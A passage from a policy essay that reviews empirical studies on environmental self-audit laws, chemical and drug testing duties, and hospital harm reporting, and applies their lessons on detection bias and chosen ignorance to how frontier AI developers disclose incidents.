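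Disclosures were rare. Stafford counts 1,158 facilities that disclosed a violation to the EPA in 2001, out of about 1.1 million it regulated. Among roughly 631,000 hazardous-waste facilities, 325 made a disclosure that year. Inspectors visited only about 3% of these facilities but found violations at around a third of those they visited. Inspectors target facilities they suspect, so the violation rate among the rest was probably much lower. Even if it was a tenth as high, some 20,000 uninspected facilities would have had a violation.

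In the same data, state immunity laws increased disclosure, but privilege laws had no significant effect. For a typical facility, immunity roughly doubled the chance of disclosing in a given year, from about two in 10,000 to about four. The effect was no longer statistically significant when Stafford looked only at the 35,000 or so largest producers of hazardous waste. Privilege may do little for disclosure because it protects the company's documents without reducing the penalty for the violations it discloses.

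Disclosure is a poor measure of auditing, though. In Stafford's theoretical model, a company may do best to audit, fix what it finds and say nothing, since the regulator can't detect a violation that is no longer there. The low disclosure numbers therefore show that the policies gave regulators little information, but companies may still have been auditing.

### What companies disclosed

Most of the violations disclosed under the Audit Policy were minor. In a 2004 study, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the cases in the policy's docket from 1994 to 1999 with violations that regulators had detected themselves. According to Stafford, over 90% of the disclosed violations were reporting and record-keeping failures. The disclosed violations would also have drawn smaller fines than the detected ones, even before any reduction under the policy.

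The docket is incomplete. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford 2005) found that one EPA regional office listed 31 self-disclosure cases on its website, but only seven of them appeared in the docket. The agency may leave out cases in which it waives the whole penalty. Those seem unlikely to be the most serious cases, so the gap probably doesn't explain why the violations in the docket look so minor.

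In *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, Stretesky compared all 551 companies that used the EPA's self-audit policy over two years with 551 that the agency had caught violating the law. Of the companies that used the policy, 58% disclosed violations of the statute that requires companies to tell the public about toxic chemicals, while 8% of the other group were caught violating it. The most common violation of this statute was failing to file a form summarising toxic releases. After Stretesky adjusted for company size, region and other factors, the odds that a company had disclosed a violation, rather than been caught, were nearly 14 times as high if the violation fell under this statute.

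A missing form can matter, for instance if it leaves firefighters unaware of what a warehouse contains. Companies also disclosed some violations with more direct consequences. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) mentions illegal shipments of hazardous waste and failures to install required air-pollution equipment among the disclosures that nearly 3,500 facilities made between 1997 and 2003. But such violations seem to have been a small minority.

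The policy's terms help explain this. It excludes violations that cause serious harm, so a company that finds one gains nothing from the policy. A company must also repay whatever it saved by not complying, which is little for an unfiled form and a lot for a missing filter. An unfiled form is also cheap to discover and to correct within 60 days. Companies might have audited thoroughly and disclosed only what the policy made worth disclosing.

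The EPA seems to have been dissatisfied with the results. The Society of Environmental Journalists reported that annual disclosures rose until 2002, fell, peaked in 2005 and then fell again. In August 2008 the agency announced two initiatives that it hoped would reverse the decline and prompt more disclosures of violations that were causing real damage to health or the environment.

### How much depended on the threat of inspection

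Most of the evidence supports the view that companies disclose mainly because they expect a regulator to catch them anyway. If so, legal protection will achieve little without inspectors. Toffel and Short report that, in an earlier study of theirs, facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or prosecution, or if the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Stafford found that hazardous-waste facilities disclosed more often if they had a history of frequent inspections, and less often if nobody had inspected them for five years.

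The EPA openly used the threat of inspections to get companies to disclose violations. It wrote to small steel mills inviting them to do so before it and the states stepped up inspections of their industry.

Stretesky came to the opposite conclusion. Companies that disclosed violations had averaged 0.89 inspections per facility in the previous two years, compared with 0.37 for those the EPA caught. But the difference disappeared once Stretesky accounted for company size, type of violation and other factors. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.04 (1 means no effect), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.16. Past enforcement actions had no significant effect either. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, the published version of the study, concludes that regulators can do relatively little to increase self-policing.

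The choice of comparison group weakens that conclusion. A better test of whether the threat of inspection makes companies disclose violations would compare companies that disclosed with companies that had violations and kept quiet. Stretesky compared them with companies that regulators caught, which had probably faced more scrutiny than companies whose violations stayed hidden. That comparison would hide at least part of any effect. In a separate study limited to the Clean Air Act, Stretesky and Gabriel did find more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections.

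The studies that support the threat of inspection as the explanation also have a weakness. Inspectors go where they expect violations, and a plant with more violations has more to disclose, so inspections and disclosures could rise together even if neither caused the other. Still, Khanna and Diah found that past inspections also predicted auditing, which is harder to explain this way. The threat of inspection probably did more than legal protection to make companies look for violations.

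Disclosure could in turn reduce the threat of inspection. Stafford estimates that a disclosure in 2001 cut a facility's chance of inspection in 2002 by four-fifths on average. For a typical facility with past violations, the chance fell from about 15% to less than 0.1%. A company could therefore disclose a missing form and face little chance of inspection the next year, when it might commit a more serious violation. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested in 2004 that minor disclosures might serve as such "red herrings".

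That estimate is less reliable than its size suggests. It rests on a few hundred disclosures and the assumption that state immunity laws affect disclosure without affecting inspections. Stafford tested that assumption and found no direct effect on inspections in these data, but Stafford's 2005 study and the work of Guerrero and Innes both found that these laws led to more inspections.

Toffel and Short also found that Clean Air Act regulators inspected facilities less after they disclosed, and that these facilities' compliance records improved. A revised version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2008), found strong evidence of both effects at facilities with clean records and none at facilities with poor ones. If that is right, habitual offenders couldn't easily reduce air-pollution inspections by disclosing. In Stafford's results for hazardous waste, by contrast, facilities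 with poor records received the largest reward. The two programmes may have treated disclosures differently.

### Why privilege and immunity may have opposite effects

Audits benefit the public mainly if they reduce pollution. Stafford's 2005 study followed about 9,500 large hazardous-waste facilities from 1992 to 2001. Regulators can detect violations only where they inspect, so Stafford estimated the chances of inspection and violation together. For a typical facility under the federal policy, adding a state privilege cut the chance of a violation from 18% to 15%, and adding immunity as well raised it to 16%. The increase from immunity is too uncertain to rely on because the estimate is only 1.5 times its standard error. The study counts a mislabelled drum and a major leak as one violation each.

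Guerrero and Innes measured toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. Using 22,408 observations, they compared each industry in each state with itself before and after a law changed. Privilege reduced emissions by about 16% in one version of their model and 8% in another, while full immunity raised them by about 12% and 5%, respectively. Laws modelled on the federal policy, which reduce penalties without abolishing them, tended to lower emissions, though less reliably.

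| Study | What it measured | Effect of privilege | Effect of immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Diah | Auditing | Not significant | Not significant |
| Khanna and Diah | Clean Air Act compliance | Worse | Not significant |
| Stafford (2007) | Disclosure to the EPA | Not significant | More |
| Stafford (2005) | Hazardous-waste violations | Fewer | Slightly more, but uncertain |
| Guerrero and Innes | Toxic emissions | Lower | Higher |
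| Guerrero and Innes | Inspections | Fewer | More |

Guerrero and Innes explain their results by two opposing effects. Both protections encourage companies to audit, which helps them catch problems early, but also make them less careful to avoid violations. Complete immunity reduces care the most, because a company that confesses pays only to correct the violation. On this account, regulators in states with immunity have to inspect more to make up for the lost deterrence.

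The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure auditing directly. If privilege reduced emissions by encouraging audits, Khanna and Diah should have found more auditing in states with a privilege. They didn't, and they found worse compliance there. The two studies' results might differ because Khanna and Diah's sample left out smaller companies, or because complying with air rules is not the same as emitting fewer toxic chemicals.

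The emissions estimates are also less precise than the large number of observations makes them appear. Every industry in a state gets a new law on the same day, so the evidence consists of a few dozen changes in state law. Only two states had immunity without privilege, and only four had privilege without immunity, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In a state that adopted both, the estimated effects partly cancel out, leaving emissions about 4% lower in the version with the larger effects.

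### Known rules and unknown hazards

Companies that audited themselves were looking for breaches of known environmental rules. A plant manager could look up the legal limit, the likely fine and the standard repair before deciding whether to audit. A frontier developer often has no such rules to check against, and a dangerous finding may not breach any rule. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in 2026, fines were a small part of the risk they faced, so a law that waived penalties would have removed little of the deterrent.

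A regulator can also measure what comes out of a chimney without the owner's help, but it would have to run something like the two-week test itself to discover that a model could help with a biological attack. The threat of inspection, which seems to have done the most to make polluters look for violations, is therefore weaker for AI unless the regulator has its own testers. Proposals to give AI developers audit privilege and penalty immunity would copy the part of the environmental system with the weaker record.

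## Chosen ignorance in chemical, drug and product testing

A chemical manufacturer deciding whether to run a cancer study on a solvent faces much the same choice as the hypothetical AI developer. There may be no legal limit to check the solvent against, nobody knows what the study will find, and a bad result could end the product. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts make it rational for such a manufacturer to skip the study.

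### Why liability can reward a manufacturer for not testing

People who develop cancer decades after exposure to a chemical can win damages only by showing that the chemical more likely than not caused their disease. Courts expect scientific evidence of this, such as animal studies or, in some jurisdictions, statistical studies of exposed people. Plaintiffs rarely have the money or time to produce this evidence. The manufacturer is better able to test the chemical, but finding harm could give plaintiffs the evidence they need. If nobody tests it, the manufacturer has what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance", because plaintiffs will probably lose.

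Some ignorance is unavoidable. Researchers can't ethically feed people a suspected carcinogen, and they would need six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Wagner's complaint is about questions that ordinary tests could answer. In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, listed 33 tests for judging a chemical's effects on health. It thought 11 could be enough for a chemical that reaches people in few ways, and one or two for a first screening. Courts make plaintiffs supply this basic information too.

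Suppose, with invented figures, that a new chemical has a one-in-five chance of causing $100 million of harm. Its maker expects to earn $20 million from it, and a cancer study costs $3 million. If the study finds harm, the company drops the product. Testing therefore costs the company $3 million plus a one-in-five chance of losing $20 million, or $7 million in expectation. The study is worth its cost to society because it prevents an expected $20 million of harm. But if victims have only a 2% chance of proving their case without the study, testing saves the company $400,000 in expected damages. The company would expect to gain from testing only if it put that chance above 35%.

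The incentive to avoid testing is stronger if the chemical has been on sale for 20 years and the harm has already happened. A study can't undo that harm, but it might raise the victims' chance of proving their case from 2% to 50%. That would add $9.6 million to the company's expected damages, so the company would refuse even a free study unless it expected the results to help prevent future harm.

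Thorough testing may not protect a manufacturer if an unexpected hazard emerges later. Many states allow a "state-of-the-art" defence, which clears a company that couldn't have known of the hazard given the science of the time, but some states reject it, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. A jury may also decide that a good testing programme fell slightly short. The company then loses the defence, and plaintiffs can use its own research against it. Wagner calls this the "penalty for knowledge".

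Companies also have reasons not to test that are unrelated to the courts. Consumers often assume that products are safe, competitors can use a published safety study for free, and a manager who skips a test may have changed jobs by the time anyone falls ill. Eads and Reuter, whose study of nine companies Wagner cites, observed that company officials may mistakenly assume a colleague has done the safety tests. A product can then go untested without anyone having chosen ignorance.

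### How far the evidence supports Wagner

The National Research Council estimated that about 80% of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals then in commerce had no toxicity data. Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997), based on a random sample of important chemicals, also concluded that most lacked the simplest safety data. Companies had not focused their testing on the chemicals they made most of, since 78% of those produced in quantities above a million pounds a year had no data, compared with 76% of those produced in smaller quantities. If fear of lawsuits or concern for exposed people had driven testing, the share without data should have been much lower among the high-volume chemicals.

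These figures show that manufacturers didn't test, but not that liability rules were the reason. The cost of testing and the lack of any reward from customers could explain most of the gap. Wagner holds the courts only partly responsible, and acknowledges that nobody seemed to have studied how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms. Such a study would be difficult because every US court required plaintiffs to offer some scientific evidence of causation, so researchers couldn't compare states with and without that rule, as the environmental researchers could with audit laws.

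Wagner also limits the argument to diseases that appear late and have many possible causes, because victims can trace an immediate injury, or a disease with almost no other cause, without the manufacturer's help. Ignorance does not protect a company if somebody else is likely to do the research, but this risk was small for chemicals. By 1987 the government had run animal cancer tests on only 308 of the 594 substances its agencies had nominated.

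In a 1992 article, Shavell argued that strict liability leads companies to learn the right amount about their risks, since they pay for any harm they fail to prevent. Wagner replies that this assumes victims can prove what harmed them. The two positions are compatible, since the company in the example above runs the study if victims are certain to prove their case and skips it if they have a 2% chance of doing so.

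Another objection is that some companies test more than this argument predicts. A study of Monsanto found that the company considered safety carefully when it developed products, although Eads and Reuter doubted that research. In their own work, senior managers' commitment had the greatest influence on how much safety research a company did. The law may therefore better explain why testing is scarce across an industry than how much a particular company tests.

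### A duty to report what nobody has to look for

Section 8(e) of the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act resembles an AI disclosure mandate. A company that "obtains information" reasonably supporting the conclusion that its chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must tell the EPA immediately. Congress was reacting to manufacturers that had kept quiet about hazards such as asbestos. The EPA at first gave companies 15 working days to report and later 30 calendar days.

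A test result alone can trigger the duty to report, even if it is preliminary. The EPA expects companies to report a significant increase in tumours in laboratory animals, even if the tumours are benign and the company believes that nobody is exposed to the chemical. Under the American AI laws, by contrast, a bad result in the hypothetical biological test would not be a critical safety incident.

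But section 8(e) doesn't require anyone to run a test. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that companies generally don't test new chemicals voluntarily before the EPA reviews them, and don't have to unless the EPA has issued a rule requiring it (GAO 2005). Before Congress amended the act in 2016, the EPA could issue such a rule only after finding that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment might be substantially exposed to it. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) concluded that the act's high legal standards had usually discouraged the EPA from using its powers.

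A company that reports a bad result can expect demands for more tests or restrictions on its product, while one with nothing to report will probably be left alone. Wagner (2004) later extended the argument about courts to regulation in general, on the ground that existing laws fail to make companies assess harm and impose more regulation on those that do. Only about 17% of manufacturers' notices to the EPA about new chemicals contained any information on long-term effects.

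The EPA partly solved this problem by learning to predict an untested chemical's toxicity by comparing its structure with those of tested ones. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history by former officials, reports that the agency received over 50,000 notices of new chemicals from 1979 on, and imposed controls or required tests for more than 30% of them. A manufacturer whose untested chemical resembles a known poison therefore can't count on the agency treating it as harmless. GAO points out that the predictions are not always accurate, especially for general health effects. They also depend on somebody having tested a similar chemical.

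The EPA's guidance partly closes another gap by saying that a company "obtains" information when it first has it or knows of it, including information that a reasonably prudent person in its position would be expected to have. This form of constructive knowledge seems to cover information that already exists, not the results of a study that nobody ran. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) gives the example of a toxicologist who is cleaning out files and finds a memo, older than the act, about a chemical's severe health effects. The company may then have to report it. Searching old files can therefore create new legal duties, as searching old logs can for an AI developer.

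### The amnesty of 1991

In the late 1980s the EPA took action against a company that had failed to report benign tumours in a rodent study. Berger and Estreicher, lawyers who advise chemical companies, say in *Revamping TSCA Section 8(e)* (2026) that this alarmed the whole industry. Many companies held old studies that they had judged not worth reporting, and the law allowed fines of up to $25,000 per day of violation. Some companies told the agency that its penalties discouraged them from auditing and reporting past studies.

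The agency denied that it had changed its interpretation of the law, but it offered a one-time amnesty. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) required each company that registered to search its files and submit every reportable study. The company would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million, and the EPA would give up its other civil claims over the late reports. The agency warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out. In changes it made that April, the EPA (1991) promised to look favourably on requests for more time from companies with many records to review, but not from those that had started late.

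About 125 companies registered, and by the end of October 1992 they had submitted studies of toxic effects numbering "clearly in the multiple thousands", according to Berger and Estreicher. No exact count is readily available. They say EPA now receives about 500 section 8(e) notices a year, so even 2,000 studies would equal four years of notices at that rate. EPA's *Basic Information* reports roughly 16,500 notices from 1977 to September 2006.

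The amnesty is direct evidence that companies withheld results. It is much weaker evidence on whether they avoided tests, since they could hand over only studies that had been done. Not all of the companies had acted in bad faith. According to the *Practitioner's Guide*, the EPA and the industry had understood the duty differently. The EPA thought some companies had misread its policy and had wrongly discounted serious results after weighing them against other evidence.

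The terms probably also inflated the number of submissions. A company reached the $1 million cap after 167 studies at $6,000 each, so submitting more cost it nothing. If it left out a study that the agency later judged reportable, it faced the full penalties. A large company therefore had good reason to submit any study it was unsure about, and the thousands of studies submitted surely included many of little importance.

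Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that a duty to disclose gives companies little reason to stop testing if they can hide the results, and the files fit that prediction. A better way to see whether the duty discourages testing would be to compare how many studies companies commissioned before and after 1991, by which time the EPA had shown that it would punish them for withholding results. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

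The amnesty provides better evidence about searches of old records. Some companies had said that very high penalties discouraged them from looking, and many agreed to search their files once the EPA offered lower, capped penalties. But the agency had also threatened companies that didn't take part, so the response can't show how much was due to lower penalties and how much to fear of enforcement.

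In the late 1990s, reports under section 8(e) alerted the EPA to PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents that had serious effects on laboratory animals and had spread to people and wildlife worldwide. The American manufacturer then phased it out. But the EPA has to read these reports before it can act on them. The EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 section 8(e) notices, and that its staff had flagged 920 of them as high interest. Non-confidential notices go directly into a public database, where plaintiffs' lawyers can find them even if the agency hasn't read them. During such a backlog, a company still bears much of the burden of disclosure, while the public gets less protection.

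### Medicines, where a company must test before it sells

A drug company that chooses not to find out whether its new medicine works or is safe can't sell it in the United States, because regulators there approve medicines on the evidence of clinical trials. Wagner cites a 1993 estimate that developing a new drug took 10 to 12 years and $231 million. Companies spend that money because they couldn't sell the drug otherwise.

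The National Research Council's estimates allow a rough comparison between medicines and products under weaker rules:

| Type of substance | Enough data for at least a partial health assessment | No toxicity data |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 36% | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 34% | 38% |
| Food additives | 19% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 16% | 56% |
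| Other chemicals, over 1 million pounds a year | 11% | 78% |
| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 12% | 76% |

(A footnote in Wagner's article puts the first figure for drugs at 92%, but that can't be right if a quarter of them had no data at all.)

Drugs and pesticides, which need approval before sale, were about three times as likely as ordinary chemicals to have enough data for an assessment. But approval can't fully explain the differences in testing. Food additives were only slightly better covered than cosmetics, although additives generally needed approval and most cosmetic ingredients didn't. Cosmetics also had more data than industrial chemicals, possibly because a customer who gets a rash from a face cream can tell which product caused it.

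Approval rules also let companies decide what else to investigate. Once a medicine is on sale, its maker may gain little from a further trial that could reveal a rare side effect. Since 2007, American law has required companies and universities to register most drug trials publicly and to post the results, normally within a year of finishing. This disclosure mandate could in principle deter optional trials.

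Even in an industry that must test its products, many legally required trial results are reported late or not at all. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

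The evidence on the number of trials is mixed. Hsu and colleagues found fewer new projects after the 2007 law, but the fall mainly reflected lessons from rivals' failures. Wang found more trials after a later rule, mostly of existing drugs. Companies were unlikely to skip the trials needed for approval, because they could not sell the drug without them. Trials of existing drugs were the easiest to skip, so the increase counts against search deterrence. However, many sponsors ignored the disclosure duty, so it may not have worried them enough to deter them from running trials.

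### What a manufacturer should have known

Most ordinary consumer products in the United States don't need approval before sale. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The wording is close to that of section 8(e), but the commission's rules go further by treating a company as knowing what it would have learned if it had checked complaints with due care.

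A toaster manufacturer that receives reports of fires can't avoid the duty by leaving them unread. The New York and Illinois rule for AI incidents is weaker, because it doesn't seem to cover files that nobody has opened. But even under the commission's rule, something usually has to prompt an inquiry, such as a complaint, so a company that receives no complaints about its toaster has little to investigate.

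Courts apply constructive knowledge more widely. Under an influential summary of American tort law, a seller must warn of dangers that it knows about or should have discovered through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". A California appeal court held that state-of-the-art testing of a medical device included long-term animal studies. In another case, the court held that such testing included follow-up studies after customers complained of toxic shock syndrome from tampons. On this view, a company is not excused for failing to run a test that a careful company would have run.

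The duty can continue after the sale. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, notes that more than 30 states require some form of warning to existing customers when a seller "knows or reasonably should know" of a substantial risk. In Spier's example, the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned in 2000 that two customers couldn't turn off the gas on their grills, though nobody had been hurt. The company contacted nearly 1,000 buyers and offered each a refund and a gift certificate, and customers returned all but two of the grills. The company won public praise, and it would have had trouble staying ignorant of the danger anyway, since a gas explosion has an obvious cause.

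Constructive knowledge helps plaintiffs much less with slow-acting chemicals. A court can reject ignorance as an excuse when a manufacturer should have run a cancer study, but plaintiffs must still show that the chemical caused their cancer. A study that was never run can't provide that evidence, and its results might have been reassuring.

Manufacturers may also fear the consequences of acting on a finding. Spier describes a model by Ben-Shahar in which withdrawing a product looks like an admission of guilt and prompts victims to sue. As a result, companies keep dangerous products on the market for too long and learn too little about their risks. A federal rule that keeps evidence of a recall out of a trial corrects both problems in the model. In practice, investors may punish a recall more than courts do. Jarrell and Peltzman, whom Spier also cites, found that shareholders of drug and car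 companies lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls, although other researchers have criticised that study.

As with environmental disclosures, car manufacturers come forward most readily when the problem is cheap to fix. They start about 80% of American car recalls, but those tend to be less expensive, while the government is more likely to start the larger ones.

### When ignorance pays

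Makers of industrial chemicals could profit from ignorance because they could sell a product without testing it, and victims could seldom trace a disease back to it. Ignorance is much less attractive when either condition is missing. Drug companies test because they can't sell a drug without evidence, even though a rare side effect may be as hard to trace as a cancer. The grill seller needed no approval, but its customers would have known at once what had injured them.

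Frontier developers in the United States can release a model without a regulator's approval, so the second condition matters more to them. Some findings resemble the faulty grill, because a company whose systems a model has broken into may notice the intrusion and identify the attacker, as Hugging Face nearly did. Help with a biological weapon is closer to the solvent. The attack would be obvious, but investigators might never learn that a model had contributed, and victims would struggle to prove that the attacker couldn't have succeeded without it. The two-week test that the developer skipped would have provided some of the best evidence on that point.

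Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes using tort law to make companies disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. A court would have to decide which tests a responsible company should have run. For chemicals, it could start from something like the National Research Council's list. Testers of AI models are still working out how to draw out a model's full abilities, so a developer could more easily argue that no accepted test existed.

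## What hospital and aviation reporting show about punishment and detection

A hospital that scans fewer patients for blood clots will usually report fewer clots, even if its patients have just as many. This distortion, called detection bias, makes organisations that look harder for problems seem worse because they report more of them. It can discourage an organisation from looking even if nobody fines it for what it finds, because readers may mistake a long list of problems for a sign of danger.

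### Blood clots in American hospitals

Clots that form in the veins after surgery can travel to the lungs and kill the patient. By 2013, American hospitals' clot rates were widely published and would soon affect how much some hospitals earned. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2013) examined whether the rates measured the quality of care or how hard hospitals looked for clots.

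Researchers combined public data on 2,838 hospitals with insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients, and sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots. Scan rates ranged from 32 per 1,000 patients in the lowest group to 167 in the highest. The rate of reported clots, adjusted for patients' risk, rose with each group, from 5.0 to 13.5 per 1,000.

Better hospitals could therefore look worse on clot rates. Hospitals in the top quarter for structural quality, a score based on size, accreditations and quality programmes, gave the recommended preventive treatment to 95.5% of patients, compared with 93.3% in the bottom quarter. But they reported 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 4.8 in the bottom quarter. A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate would tend to pick one that gave preventive treatment slightly less often.

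More clots could also lead to more scans, since doctors scan patients who have symptoms. Adjustments based on insurance claims may also miss some differences in how ill patients were. But other studies support the idea that more scanning finds clots that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study in which trauma patients had weekly ultrasound scans, and doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots found.

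Extra scans may mostly find small clots. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* compared 16 studies that recorded how many patients had lung scans. Differences in scanning accounted for 69% of the variation in rates of lung clots of any size, but only 14% of the variation for clots outside the smallest arteries, a link too weak to distinguish from chance. Detection bias may therefore affect counts of severe events less, because severe events are often noticed anyway. This is of little help to an AI regulator, because it depends on developers most for the events that nobody else would notice.

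### Two developers with the same risk

Suppose developers A and B each hold 100 million transcripts of their models' work, and each set contains 20 cases where the model did something harmful that nobody had authorised. A reviews a random half of its transcripts and finds ten cases, while B reviews a random tenth and finds two. If both report everything they find, A appears five times as dangerous as B.

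If A then improves its safeguards and halves the number of cases, it will find five the next year and still look worse than B. A could reduce its count to two without improving its safeguards by reviewing only a tenth of its transcripts, which would also save money. A disclosure mandate gives A this incentive if the public or the regulator judges developers by the number of incidents they report.

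Dividing by the number of transcripts reviewed solves the problem in this example, because both developers found one case per five million. But a developer with a small budget would sensibly start with the most suspicious transcripts. If the tenth that B reviewed contained eight of its 20 cases, B would have found four per five million and would look four times as dangerous as A. Similarly, the hospitals that scanned least reported roughly 16 clots per 100 scans and those that scanned most reported about eight, so ranking hospitals by clots per scan would make those that scanned least seem the most dangerous.

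To compare the two developers fairly, someone must search both sets of records in the same way. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that valid conclusions about a whole population require a sample drawn with known probabilities. A government auditor has done this twice in American hospitals.

### How much harm hospitals record

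The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had doctors review the medical records of a national sample of patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. It then asked each hospital whether its own systems had captured the harm the doctors found. Because this method doesn't depend on staff reports, it can show how much harm those reports leave out. HHS OIG published the first results in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and figures from the second review in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).

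| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients harmed by their care | 27% | 25% |
| Harm events with a response from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Events the hospital had captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Events that states required hospitals to report | 35 of all 293 | 8 of the 94 captured |
| Events that hospitals reported to a state | 3 | 1 |

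HHS OIG estimates that hospitals missed 86% of harm events in 2008 and 49% in 2018, with the rest of the 2018 events unclear. OIG treats the drop as a sign of improvement, but the 2008 figure covers only incident reporting systems, while the 2018 figure also includes other surveillance. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals most often caught the 2018 events through medical record reviews or real-time patient monitoring. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether staff had become more willing to report.

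In both 2008 and 2018, about half the states required hospitals to report certain kinds of serious harm. The 2008 results suggest that these mandates produced few reports, mainly because hospitals had not identified most of the reportable events. In 2018, hospitals also failed to report seven events that they had identified and should have reported to a state. Two of these contributed to a patient's death, and two caused permanent harm.

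Hospitals did somewhat better at meeting a federal reporting duty backed by a financial penalty. Medicare can cut a hospital's payments by 1% if the hospital doesn't routinely report certain infections, and hospitals reported four of the nine captured infections that this duty covered. The numbers are small, and HHS OIG counted an answer of "don't know" as a failure to report. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that a mandate alone will supply regulators with information.

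The figures don't show whether the state mandates changed how hard hospitals looked for harm, because the 2025 memo doesn't compare states with and without mandates. Hospitals could apparently ignore the mandates fairly safely, so the mandates probably gave them little reason to stop looking, as Polinsky and Shavell's model would predict.

### Failure to recognise an event, and fear of reporting it

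Legal protection can help only if staff know that something reportable has happened and are afraid to report it. Hospital administrators told HHS OIG they thought 62% of all the 2008 events went unreported because staff did not see them as reportable. In some cases there was no obvious error, and in others the harm was minor or a known side effect of treatment. Staff reported only one of 17 events involving catheters, a common cause of harm.

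Another 25% were events of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report the event. The published reasons don't include fear of punishment. That is weak evidence that staff weren't afraid, because the answers came from managers, who may not know about such fear or may not want to admit it to a federal auditor.

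Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, although a fall can easily lead to blame. Hospitals made falls a focus of their safety work, so staff probably knew they had to report them. Staff reported two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability (11%), close to the 14% for all events. If fear were the main obstacle to reporting, staff would probably have reported the most serious events much less often than minor ones. But severe harm is also easier to notice, which could have offset some of the effect of fear.

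The 2018 results again suggest that the definition of harm affects which events hospitals capture. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions and recommends a common classification for hospitals to use. HHS OIG had already recommended a list of potentially reportable events in 2012.

Hospital staff may have a reasonable case for defining harm more narrowly. A commentary in RACmonitor objects that the Inspector General counts complications that good care can't always prevent, such as pneumonia in a patient with a feeding tube. The Inspector General's own reviewers judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm in 2018 (HHS OIG, 2022). But a hospital can't tell which complications are preventable if it doesn't record them.

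AI developers can also fail to recognise what they have found, as OpenAI did with the alerts that came before the Hugging Face attack. A promise not to punish the company would not have helped its leaders understand those alerts.

### What the 2005 Act protects

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses hospitals' fear that their own investigations will help people sue them. A hospital can send reports and analyses of harm to a patient safety organisation, which studies cases from many hospitals and advises them on prevention. Material it prepares for this purpose is confidential and privileged, so plaintiffs generally can't obtain it or use it in court, and regulators can't use it in disciplinary proceedings. A narrow exception covers evidence of a crime, which a judge must first examine in private. The Act also forbids employers to retaliate against staff who report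 in good faith.

The privilege does not cover a patient's medical record, billing information or other original records, or information that the hospital keeps separately for another purpose. An injured patient can still sue, obtain the medical record and question the nurses and doctors. If hospital staff meet to work out why a patient received the wrong drug, the Act can protect their analysis, but the court can still obtain the entry in the patient's chart. The hospital also remains liable for the injury, so the Act provides an audit privilege but no penalty immunity.

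Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the Act didn't protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. Under that reading, each new reporting mandate reduces what a hospital can keep privileged. A hospital also can't satisfy a state's reporting mandate by sending its report to a patient safety organisation instead.

There is little evidence on whether the Act made care safer or led hospitals to find more harm. The detailed rules took effect in January 2009, so the Inspector General's two reviews allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Hospitals captured a larger share of harm in the second review, but the broader measure explains at least part of the increase. About a quarter of patients suffered harm in both years. The Act applied nationwide, so no state can serve as a comparison.

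Confidentiality also makes the Act harder to evaluate. HHS OIG found that hospitals had voluntarily reported seven of the 79 captured events that no rule required them to report. It had to leave out reports to patient safety organisations because the Act protects them, so hospitals may have shared many more events. Administrators mostly blamed missed harm on staff not seeing it as reportable, so the Act probably had limited scope to improve detection anyway.

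### How NASA protects pilots who report

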